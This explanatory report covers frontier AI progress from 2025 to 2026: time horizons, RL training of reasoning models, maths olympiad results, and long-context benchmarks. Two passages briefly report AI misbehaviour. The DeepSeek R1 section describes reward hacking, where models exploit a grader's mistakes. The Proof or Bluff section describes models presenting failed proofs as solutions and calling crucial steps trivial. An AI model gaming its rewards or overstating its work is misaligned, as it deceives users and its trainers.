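# Frontier AI models from early 2025 to early 2026: what they became able to do, and whether progress is speeding up

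## What does it mean to say that AI progress is speeding up?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. Between early 2025 and early 2026, a handful of companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, released models that reasoned better through many steps, took in longer documents, used software tools and finished longer pieces of work alone. It is easy to show that the models improved, but harder to establish whether they improved faster than before. People use "AI is speeding up" to mean at least three different things, and on an ordinary chart, exponential growth at a constant rate looks a lot like growth whose rate is increasing.

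### The basic terms

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. It reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To answer a question, it predicts one token, adds it to the text, and predicts again. A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. It learns to do this mostly through reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, dates the first reasoning models to September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini.

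A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models score so high that the test no longer separates them. This makes it hard to measure the speed of progress, which requires scoring older and newer models on the same scale. Two measures are meant to address this problem. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025), written for the testing nonprofit METR, introduced the time horizon, which expresses a model's ability as a length of human work. METR times human experts on each task, fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the human time, and finds the task length at which that chance is 50% (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*).

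A language model alone only produces text. It becomes an agent when it runs in a loop, where it acts through tools (opening a file, running a program), sees the result and decides what to do next. The software that supplies the tools and runs the loop is called the scaffold, and a score depends on both the model and its scaffold. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a revision of its measurements, compares the same models on the same tasks under two software setups. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 both did significantly better under the older one. o3's estimated horizon was 94 minutes under the older setup and 78 minutes under the newer one.

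### Where things stood in January 2025

At the start of 2025, OpenAI's o1 had the longest horizon of the models METR measured, at about 39 minutes. In the figures Epoch AI collects from METR, the other leading models were Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 30 minutes, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, at 27. GPT-4o, which did not reason at length before answering, had a horizon of 9 minutes. These numbers are rough, and METR's margin of error for o1 ran from 18 to 84 minutes.

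Three of the tasks that Kwa and colleagues used illustrate this level. Finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation took a person about nine minutes. Writing a script to convert data from one format to another, with only examples to reveal the rules, took 56 minutes. Making a financial testing program run many times faster by rewriting parts of it for a graphics chip took about eight hours. Based on o1's curve, the model would probably fix the bug, would write a working conversion script somewhat less than half the time, and would have very little chance of completing the eight-hour job. Long tasks also differ in kind from a series of short ones. METR's typical multi-hour task is debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

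The main releases of the following thirteen months, with one from just before, came on these dates in Epoch AI's records:

| Date | Model | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| 17 December 2024 | o1 | OpenAI |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek |
| 24 February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic |
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google DeepMind |
| 16 April 2025 | o3 | OpenAI |
| 22 May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic |
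| 9 July 2025 | Grok 4 | xAI |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI |
| 29 September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic |
| 6 November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind |
| 24 November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | OpenAI |
| 5 February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI |

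Such a list of releases cannot show on its own that progress is speeding up, even though the entries bunch up towards the end, because companies choose how often to release. A company that splits one large improvement into four small ones adds more entries without reaching the same capability any sooner. The number of releases also affects rankings. Claude Opus 4.6 was second of 156 models when it came out, and Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.6*, an entry in its model database, later put it 42nd of 248. That fall reflects how many models arrived as well as how good they were.

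### Doing something sometimes and doing it dependably

A 50% horizon is the task length at which an agent succeeds about half the time, which is less reliable than we would expect a competent colleague to be. How the failures are distributed matters a great deal. The agent might have an even chance of success on every task of that length, or it might always succeed on some and never on others, with an average of about 50%.

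METR's data on GPT-5 fall between these, closer to the second than one might guess. METR gives each agent six independent runs at each task. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. That range includes GPT-5's horizon on METR's original task set. If each run had a 50% chance of success, GPT-5 would have succeeded all six times on about one task in 64.

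So GPT-5 was already dependable at some two-hour tasks, and retrying would not have helped with the ones it always failed. The difficulty for a user is knowing in advance which kind of task they have. Researchers measure dependability with a stricter score called pass^k, the probability that a model succeeds in all of *k* independent attempts at the same task. Even a small failure rate lowers this score noticeably. A model that succeeds on 80% of attempts will succeed five times in a row about a third of the time, and one that succeeds on 99% will do so 95% of the time.

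METR also reports horizons at 80% success, but not at higher success rates. Measuring a 99% horizon would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could swing the result. METR expects the trend at higher reliability to resemble the trends at 50% and 80%, which have closely matched each other. That is a sensible guess, but it concerns only the rate of growth. The 99% horizon could double as quickly as the others and still be very short.

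### Why steady doubling looks like a take-off

A quantity that doubles every *d* months doubles 12/*d* times a year, so it grows by a factor of 2^(12/*d*). Halving the doubling time therefore squares the yearly growth factor. For example, a quantity grows about 3.3-fold in a year if it doubles every 7 months, and about 11-fold if it doubles every 3.5 months.

Two imaginary time horizons both start at 30 minutes. One doubles every 7 months throughout. The other doubles every 7 months until month 14, then every 3.5 months.

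| Month | Constant doubling time | Doublings so far | Doubling time halves at month 14 | Doublings so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 minutes | 0 | 30 minutes | 0 |
| 7 | 1 hour | 1 | 1 hour | 1 |
| 14 | 2 hours | 2 | 2 hours | 2 |
| 21 | 4 hours | 3 | 8 hours | 4 |
| 28 | 8 hours | 4 | 32 hours | 6 |

On an ordinary axis, where equal distances stand for equal numbers of hours, both lines bend upwards. Even the constant one gains 4 hours in its last seven months, more than the 3.5 hours it gained in the 21 months before, although its growth rate stays the same. The apparent elbow depends on where the chart ends. Extending the constant line to month 56, where it reaches 128 hours, flattens everything up to month 28 into the bottom sixteenth of the chart and creates a new elbow further to the right.

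A logarithmic axis gives equal space to each doubling rather than each hour, so it plots the "doublings so far" columns. The constant case becomes a straight line through 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the other line bends visibly at month 14. This is why METR and Epoch AI look for speed-ups on a logarithmic scale. From here on, "speeding up" means that the doubling time is getting shorter.

Public discussion often doesn't distinguish fast progress from progress that is speeding up. In February 2026, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* described the mood around METR's chart and quoted a METR researcher who expected things to become "totally insane and chaotic". Someone could expect that even if the doubling time stayed constant. If it stayed at seven months, a time horizon of one hour would grow to about 35 hours, most of a working week, in three years.

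Measured in hours, a constant doubling time is already a speed-up, because the time horizon grows by more hours each year than the year before. But by that definition every exponential is always accelerating, so the term can't be used to identify a moment when something changed. The ECI avoids this problem in practice because its scale already behaves like the logarithm of the time horizon, so steady progress is a constant number of points a year and a speed-up is a steeper line. Equal steps on either scale aren't guaranteed to be equal gains in ability. If the tests change in character partway along, the line can bend even though the models are improving exactly as before.

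A departure from the old trend doesn't always mean that progress has sped up. A new technique can lift all later models by a fixed amount without changing the doubling time. On a logarithmic chart, this produces a second line parallel to the old one but higher. Over a few months, such a jump is nearly impossible to tell from a steeper slope. Reasoning models seem to have brought both a jump and a steeper slope. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports both on three of the four measures it examined, with the new trend two to three times as steep as the old one.

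### Three claims that share one phrase

The broadest claim is that progress has been faster since 2024 than it was before. METR's revised figures give a doubling time of 196 days since 2019 (about 3.6-fold growth a year), 131 days for models since 2023 (about 7-fold) and 89 days for models since 2024 (about 17-fold). METR rounds 196 days to seven months, which slightly understates the long-run pace. Epoch AI dates the speed-up on the ECI to April 2024, when the rate rose from about 8 points a year to about 15.

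A narrower claim is that the pace rose during 2025, so that models improved faster in the autumn than in the spring. This doesn't follow from the broad claim, though people often assume it does. If the pace rose in 2024 and then held, progress throughout 2025 was faster than in earlier years but didn't speed up during the year. Some of the evidence fits this pattern. METR wrote in January 2026 that the models it measured over 2025 had improved at a rate in line with the historical trend, and Epoch AI describes the best ECI score as rising at a steady 14 points a year from September 2024.

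A change within one year is also hard to detect. A 7-month doubling time means 1.8-fold growth in six months, and a 3.5-month doubling time means 3.3-fold growth. These differ by a factor of 1.8, while METR's margin of error for a single model is often a factor of two in either direction. Models that take the same tasks share part of that error, so comparisons between them are somewhat more reliable than the margins suggest. Even so, one surprisingly good model cannot show which rate is right, and half a year of data rarely can.

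Another claim is that the pace rose *again* from late 2025. Its baseline is the period that the broad claim already counts as fast, so the two increases multiply. If the pace doubled in 2024 and again in late 2025, progress would be about four times as fast as in 2023. In spring 2026 the evidence was mixed. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd noted that Anthropic's new model Mythos represented about six months of progress in two on the company's internal version of the ECI, but that Anthropic's index and Epoch AI's probably weigh different skills.

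The strongest statement of this claim came in November 2026 from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's central estimate was roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range from about 1.3 to 3 times, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026). AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. The estimate covers one company, so it doesn't by itself show that the whole frontier sped up.

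By then the tests were also reaching their limits. METR had warned since May that its time-horizon estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. The full title of its November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), also says that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

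## How did models get better at reasoning through many steps?

Models became better at reasoning in 2025 mainly because developers changed how they trained them. They had a model write its own solutions to problems with known answers and reinforced the reasoning that led to correct answers, instead of giving it more worked solutions to imitate. OpenAI did this first with o1 but published little about its method. DeepSeek described its method in detail in January 2025, so its model R1 is the best case to learn from.

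### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek started from a base model, which has learned only to continue text. It first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning (RL) alone, with no human examples of reasoning (DeepSeek-AI, *DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). DeepSeek instructed the model to reason before answering but gave it no guidance on how to reason.

The reward was based on simple rules. A program compared the final answer to a maths problem with the known one, and ran the code for a coding problem against tests. A second reward, with equal weight, was for putting answers in the right format. Neither reward graded the reasoning itself. DeepSeek chose not to use a neural network to grade reasoning tasks, because during long training a model tends to find and exploit the grader's mistakes.

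The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, rates each answer against other answers to the same question:

1. The model writes a group of answers to one question.
2. The rules give each answer a reward, say 1 for right and 0 for wrong.
3. The method subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is that answer's advantage.
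4. An update to the model makes the tokens of answers with a positive advantage more likely, and the tokens of answers with a negative advantage less likely.

If the model writes eight answers and two are right, the mean reward is 2/8, or 0.25. The two right answers are 0.75 from the mean and the six wrong ones are 0.25 from it, so the average squared distance is (2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²)/8 = 0.1875. The standard deviation is the square root of that, 0.433. Each right answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58.

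If only one of the eight answers were right, its advantage would be +2.65, so rare successes count for more. If all eight were right, or all eight wrong, every reward would equal the mean and the model would learn nothing from the group. The model therefore learns only from questions it sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, which matters a lot in the debate over whether RL teaches anything new.

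The method assigns credit crudely, giving every token in a right answer the same advantage, including tokens in false starts. But over enough questions, helpful habits, such as checking a result, appear more often in right answers than in wrong ones, so the updates make them more likely. To keep training stable, the method limits how much one update can gain from changing an answer's probability, and it penalises drift from a reference copy of the model.

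DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, sampling 16 answers to each of 32 questions at every step. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school contest in which every answer is a whole number, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although training did not reward length. The word "wait" became much more common where the model went back over its work. When DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length at step 8,200, accuracy and answer length both jumped.

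R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. So for R1, DeepSeek first trained on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then ran RL with a small reward for sticking to one language. It collected good answers from the resulting model, trained on those along with ordinary writing tasks, and finished with another round of RL that also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness. This final round did use neural judges, because no rule can check whether a letter is well written. DeepSeek used their preference scores only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because it found that using them for longer led to reward hacking.

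### Why longer answers help

A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, which limits the work it can do if it has to answer at once. Writing out intermediate results lets it do more computation and build on those results in later tokens. It also lets the model detect a mistake and try a different approach.

A model can also use inference compute to generate several separate answers to the same question. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised R1-Zero's AIME score from 77.9% to 86.7%. Voting works when the wrong answers differ from one another. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and no single wrong answer more than 10% of the time, a large enough vote will nearly always pick the right one. But if the model's most common answer is wrong, voting will select that answer more consistently than a single attempt would.

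With a perfect checker to pick out correct answers, a model can solve a problem even if most of its attempts fail. A model that succeeds on 5% of attempts has about a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in 64 independent attempts (1 − 0.95⁶⁴). This is one reason models improved so quickly at coding problems with tests and maths problems with known answers. The tests and answers already existed, and could be used to check attempts both in training and when choosing which one to keep.

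### Small gains per step add up to much longer tasks

Suppose a task has *n* steps, the model gets each one right with probability *p*, and a single mistake ruins the result. Then the model completes the task with probability *pⁿ*. It succeeds half the time when *pⁿ* = 0.5, which means *n* = ln 0.5 / ln *p*. For *p* close to 1, this is about 0.69 divided by the error rate per step, so halving the error rate roughly doubles the number of steps the model can complete half the time.

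| Accuracy per step | Errors per 1,000 steps | Steps finished half the time | Steps finished 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 7 | 2 |
| 95% | 50 | 14 | 4 |
| 99% | 10 | 69 | 22 |
| 99.5% | 5 | 138 | 45 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 693 | 223 |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) argues that raising a model's accuracy per step from 99% to 99.5% doubles the length of task it can complete, though the change would barely show on a test of single steps. Each further doubling needs a smaller gain in accuracy, so a model can seem to have stopped improving on short questions while the length of task it can complete is still growing exponentially.

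The derivation assumes that every step is equally hard, that errors are independent, and that the model never corrects one. Sinha and colleagues tested what happens in practice with a very simple task. They gave each model a dictionary pairing common five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. At every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The model already had the knowledge and the plan it needed, so it only had to carry out the plan.

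The models answered without reasoning first, and all but the smallest were almost perfectly accurate on the first step. But even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had the wrong total in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, that would have taken 69 turns, so accuracy was falling as the task went on.

To find out why, the researchers edited the record of earlier turns. When every total in the record was correct, very large models were still near-perfect at turn 100. Accuracy at turn 100 fell steadily as the researchers planted more wrong totals, and using a bigger model didn't prevent this. A model trained to continue text in the style of what came before apparently also continues a run of mistakes. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer were unaffected, even when every earlier total was wrong.

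Reasoning also let models do more in one go. When the researchers asked for many additions in a single turn, DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four when it answered directly, while R1, built on the same base model, managed more than 100. The longest sums that leading models got right at least 80% of the time, as of September 2025, were:

| Model | Steps in one turn |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 |
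| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

The formula implies that Gemini 2.5 Pro was about 99.81% accurate per step and GPT-5 about 99.99%. That difference of less than 0.2 percentage points accounts for the 18-fold difference in length.

It is less clear how much of this carries over to real work. Adding numbers has one obvious next step and no way to recover from a mistake, while an agent fixing software can run its program, see the error and go back. METR's repeated runs of GPT-5 don't fit *pⁿ* well either. If the failures were random slips, GPT-5 would have had mixed results on nearly all tasks close to its time horizon, but it either always passed or always failed most of them. The formula explains why long tasks are sensitive to small errors, but it can't predict a time horizon alone.

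### From failed proofs to olympiad gold

By early 2025 reasoning models were matching top human contestants at the AIME, where only the final number counts. The USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), the next level up, requires complete proofs. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave leading models its six problems within hours of the problems' release in March 2025, before the solutions could enter any model's training data. Each model tried every problem four times. Four experts with experience at or near national-team level marked the solutions, with two experts scoring each one out of seven.

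Most models got almost nothing. Out of 42 points, the average scores were 2.0 for DeepSeek-R1, 1.5 for Claude 3.7, 1.2 for o1-pro and 0.9 for o3-mini. Running o1-pro cost $228, over a hundred times as much as DeepSeek-R1, yet it scored lower. Of the models available before the problems came out, only Gemini 2.5 Pro did noticeably better, with 10.3. Among newer models added later, an updated DeepSeek-R1 from May reached 12.6, or 30%.

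The models almost always presented their failed proofs as solutions, whereas human contestants usually know when they haven't solved a problem. The models dismissed crucial steps as "trivial" and assumed that patterns in small cases held in general. Some put a final answer in a box even when the problem had none. These failures are what one would expect from training that rewards the final answer and ignores the argument leading to it. The marking was also hard to automate, because some of the AI graders that Petrov and colleagues tried inflated the scores by as much as 22 times.

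Four months later, two companies reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), which also asks for proofs. An advanced version of Google's Gemini Deep Think solved five of the six problems perfectly, for 35 points out of 42. In 2024, experts had to translate the problems into a formal language for Google's systems, which then needed two to three days of computation. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that the new system read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the contest's 4.5-hour limit. It explored several lines of reasoning in parallel and combined them. Google had also trained it with new RL techniques on theorem-proving data and given it a collection of good solutions and some general hints about IMO problems.

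IMO coordinators graded Google's proofs by the same criteria as the students' but did not examine the system that produced them. OpenAI also solved five problems, but Axios reported in *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) that the company never officially entered. OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, said the company's experimental general-purpose model worked under the contestants' rules, without tools or internet. Former IMO medallists graded the model's work.

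Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that between March and July models mostly became more reliable, rather than learning a great deal of new mathematics. The five problems they solved rated between 5 and 25 on a difficulty scale by the American team coach Evan Chen, and Google's model had already solved a USAMO problem rated 30 in May. The sixth problem rated 50, one of only three that hard since 2000, and no language model found even the right answer to it. So the contest had no problems between 30 and 50, the range where a new ability would have shown.

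Epoch AI also notes that a UCLA professor got a gold-level result from the ordinary Gemini 2.5 Pro using only a scaffold that had the model check and repair its drafts. This raised the score from 31.6%, for the best of 32 attempts, to five problems out of six. The model already had the ability but did not use it reliably. Still, writing five proofs without a logical gap, with one submission each, is an achievement in a field where no program could mark the work, and it answers the main complaint of *Proof or Bluff?* directly.

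By spring 2026, olympiad problems were becoming too easy to measure the best models' progress. On the new USAMO problems that March, GPT-5.4 scored 95%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 74% and Claude Opus 4.6 47%, according to the training company Enterprise DNA, citing the testing platform MathArena. A panel of three AI models did the grading this time, so the comparison with 2025 isn't exact, but grading errors couldn't plausibly explain a rise from near zero to 95%.

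Scores on tests with checkable answers rose over the same period. Epoch AI's FrontierMath consists of private problems that are much harder than those in school contests, with some at research level. The best models solved under 2% of them in November 2024. In December 2025, OpenAI reported about 40% for GPT-5.2, excluding the hardest tier. Petrov and colleagues note that FrontierMath also grades only answers, so a model can get credit for a flawed argument that happens to reach the right one.

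Humanity's Last Exam is a test of expert-level questions from many fields. OpenAI's o1 got fewer than 10% right when the test appeared in January 2025, and Google reported 37.5% for Gemini 3 Pro in November. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few before-and-after pictures of coloured grids. Reasoning models scored in the low single digits when it was released in March 2025. OpenAI reported about 53% for GPT-5.2 in December, and Anthropic about 69% for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Solving these puzzles depends on finding an unfamiliar rule rather than recalling facts, so the rise is hard to explain by models having read more.

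Research mathematics was the obvious next test, but it was harder to control. OpenAI tried the First Proof problems, a set of research questions, in early 2026. People chose the best of a few attempts on some of them, and the company said the process fell short of a properly controlled evaluation.

### Did Apple show that the reasoning was an illusion?

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple argued in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models fail beyond a certain level of difficulty, even with more thinking. They used four puzzles whose difficulty they could increase in small steps. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In another puzzle, River Crossing, pairs of people cross a river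 in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom.

The researchers compared models with and without reasoning, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its two modes. They allowed up to 64,000 tokens and took 25 samples at each level of difficulty. On the easiest puzzles, the models without reasoning did as well or better and used fewer tokens. Reasoning helped on puzzles of medium difficulty. Past a certain puzzle size, the accuracy of both kinds of model fell to zero. Near that point, the reasoning models began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution method didn't help, which would be surprising if finding the method was the difficult part.

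In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the tests. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, so models were marked wrong for not solving impossible puzzles. Long Hanoi solutions exceed the output limit, and models sometimes wrote that they were stopping to keep the answer short. When asked instead for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, several models nearly always succeeded, though there were few trials.

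The point about River Crossing is correct, and Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible cases from a later version. The argument about the output limit is weaker. At Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens a move, 64,000 tokens is enough for 12 disks, but the models collapsed at around eight, which needs only 2,550. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiments with Gemini 2.5 Pro, asking for only a few moves at a time. The model still failed at about eight disks. On solvable River Crossing puzzles, it handled 100 pairs with a boat for four but struggled with four or five pairs and a boat for three.

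A more convincing explanation for Hanoi comes from *pⁿ*. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves. A model that gets 99% of moves right would finish five disks 73% of the time, seven disks 28%, eight disks 8% and nine disks less than 1%. Plotted against the number of disks, that looks like a collapse, although the model's accuracy per move stays the same. It would also explain why knowing the method didn't help, since the models went wrong in carrying it out. Sinha and colleagues interpret Apple's result this way.

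*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that splits work into small steps and corrects errors along the way. The system completed a Tower of Hanoi puzzle of more than a million moves without a mistake. A single model working straight through would need an error rate below one in a million moves to have even odds of doing the same.

Slips don't explain everything Apple found. Steady small errors wouldn't make the models' effort fall near the collapse point. Nor can a single error rate per step explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct Hanoi moves but failed a River Crossing puzzle that takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen few River Crossing examples in training. That fits Gemini 2.5 Pro's struggles with tight puzzles, and it means skill in one kind of reasoning was a poor guide to skill in another. But the paper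 is now weak evidence of a permanent limit, because its models date from early 2025 and the later olympiad proofs needed far more than reciting a familiar procedure.

### Does RL teach anything new?

A more technical objection is that RL may only make a model more likely to produce reasoning that its base model could already produce. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. (Pass^k requires success on every attempt.) Pass@1 measures ordinary performance, while pass@k with *k* in the hundreds shows how many problems a model can solve at all.

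The RL-trained models solved more problems at *k* = 1, as expected. But as *k* rose into the tens and hundreds, their base models matched them and then solved more, on maths, code and questions about images. On one maths benchmark, the share of problems solved at *k* = 128 was about nine percentage points higher for a 32-billion-parameter base model than for its RL-trained version.

For example, suppose the base model solves each of two problems on 5% of attempts. After RL, it solves the first on 90% of attempts and never solves the second. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 5% to 45%. But with 64 attempts at each problem, the base model has about a 96% chance of solving either one, while the trained model will solve only the first. RL has concentrated the model's attempts on what was working, and the model no longer tries the rarer approach that solved the second problem.

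A model that gets hundreds of tries can reach a correct answer by luck. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school-level problems that the base model could solve, and found at least one valid argument for 24 out of 25. They also found that distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's reasoning, did expand the range of problems it could solve.

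Later work on small models mostly agrees. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 problems that a model got wrong before RL and right after it. Given 64 attempts, the model could solve all 29 even before RL, though 2,000 further steps of training did bring a modest real gain. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), the base model solved 20 of 30 problems in 64 attempts, and the RL version solved 19. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) summarises a result by Karan and Du, who matched RL's performance without any training by resampling from the base model in a cleverer way.

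This is not surprising, because group-relative training reinforces nothing when every answer in a group is wrong, so the base model has to succeed occasionally. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) reviews theoretical work with a similar conclusion, that in many cases RL can succeed only if the base model already has some chance of producing the kind of answer wanted.

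Other studies, which use different kinds of training or longer tasks, suggest that RL can take a model beyond its base. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that this happens when the training follows a curriculum, usually from easier problems to harder ones. On *MATH-Beyond* (2025), a benchmark of problems that base models fail to solve in 1,024 attempts, models trained with RL solve a modest share and distilled models solve considerably more. The clearest evidence is from *KARL* (2026), which trained agents to search for information over many steps. RL raised the agents' best score however many attempts they were given, and they solved tasks they had never solved before.

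Agents might differ because their tasks can take many steps. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) describes two views of RL, one that it only brings out abilities the base model already had and the other that it builds new, composite ones. On a long enough task, sharpening old abilities has much the same effect as building new ones. Suppose a task has 100 steps and the base model gets each one right 90% of the time. It will complete the whole task about once in 38,000 attempts, so any realistic pass@k test would count the task as beyond its ability. If RL raises the success rate on each step to 99%, the model completes the task more than a third of the time, without having learned any new steps.

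Yue and colleagues are probably right about short maths problems and the training recipes they tested, on models of up to 32 billion parameters. But their result doesn't establish a limit on what RL can add to an agent, especially at the leading companies, which were putting far more computation into it by the end of 2025.

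## Did models learn to use long inputs, or only to accept them?

Models need the large amounts of text they write while reasoning and read as agents to be available as they work. A model's context window is the most text, counted in tokens, that it can take in at once. It includes instructions, documents, earlier conversation, tool results and the model's own reasoning. *The million token models*, from aicentral, equates ten million tokens with about 15,000 pages, so a million-token window holds roughly 1,500 pages.

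Google already offered windows of that size in 2024. Between early 2025 and early 2026, models became much better at using them, but the gains varied widely by company and by type of task.

### Why long inputs are costly and hard

A language model uses attention to relate the parts of a text to one another. It compares each token with every earlier one, gives each earlier token a weight, and draws most on those with the highest weights. A text of *n* tokens therefore needs about *n*²/2 comparisons each time the model applies attention. That is 32 million comparisons for 8,000 tokens and 500 billion for a million, so a text 125 times as long needs about 15,600 times as many comparisons.

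A model's total computation rises less steeply than attention's alone, because the rest grows in proportion to the length of the text. Developers have also found ways to skip comparisons. DeepSeek V3.2, one of the models described in *CypherTurn* (2026), compares each token with only a limited selection of earlier ones, so attention's computation grows almost in proportion to length.

Long inputs are also harder to use well. The attention weights add up to a fixed total, so any weight on other text in the window leaves less for a relevant sentence. A million-token input also usually contains many more passages that look relevant but aren't.

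### Advertised windows and usable ones

The early 2025 figures below come from Epoch AI, and those for early 2026 from *CypherTurn* and *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of published results.

| Developer | Early 2025 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o1: 200,000 tokens | GPT-5.4: 1 million |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 200,000 | Claude Opus 4.6: 1 million |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.0 Pro: 2 million | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 1 million |
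| Chinese developers | DeepSeek-R1: 130,000 | Kimi K2.5: 256,000 |

Google's context window shrank. OpenAI offered a million tokens with GPT-4.1 in April 2025, went back to 256,000 with GPT-5.2 (400,000 in some configurations), and returned to a million with GPT-5.4 in March 2026, charging double for the longest inputs. Meta made the largest claim, advertising ten million tokens for Llama 4 Scout in April 2025.

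Epoch AI compared these windows with each model's usable length, the longest input at which it was still 80% accurate on two long-input benchmarks. The usable length was 464 tokens for Llama 4 Scout, which is less than a page, about 2,400 for GPT-4.1, about 19,600 for o1, and about 126,000 for o3. Epoch AI found that the longest windows had grown about 30-fold a year since mid-2023, while the usable length for top models had grown more than 250-fold in nine months.

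The second figure is fragile. The March 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro seems to appear twice in Epoch AI's data under slightly different labels, once at about 122,500 tokens and once at about 13,600. When accuracy declines gently with length, a small change in accuracy moves the 80% point a long way. The record rose 128-fold between September 2024 and June 2025, from 6,855 tokens to 876,930, but only 21-fold if we leave out the June version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Usable length clearly grew very fast, but we can't determine the rate precisely from these data.

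### From finding a sentence to finding the right one

How much of its context window a model can use depends on the task. The oldest test is the needle in a haystack, which *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) describes as planting a sentence at different depths of an unrelated document and asking about it. The mismatch makes the sentence stand out. By April 2025, all three GPT-4.1 models had passed this test, according to The Decoder.

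RULER extends the test with several kinds of needle, chains of facts to follow, and tasks such as finding the most common words in a long list. Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in 2024, already scored 94.4% on inputs of 128,000 tokens.

NoLiMa removes the words that a question shares with its answer, which simpler tests leave in as a clue. In an example from *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), the text mentions that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. The model can't find the answer by searching for "Dresden", so it has to connect the opera house with the city.

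This makes a large difference, at least for small models. In *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B's score on NoLiMa fell from 36.7% at 4,000 tokens to 17.2% at 32,000, and Qwen3-4B's fell from 30.6% to 4.0%. Over the same range, both models lost only about ten points on an ordinary question-answering test.

MRCR (multi-round coreference resolution) became the main test that developers reported. In this test, a long conversation contains several nearly identical requests, such as several for a poem about tapirs, and the model must reproduce the answer to, say, the third. To do this, it has to find all the candidates and keep them in order. The hardest version has eight such requests, and the score measures how closely the output matches the correct answer.

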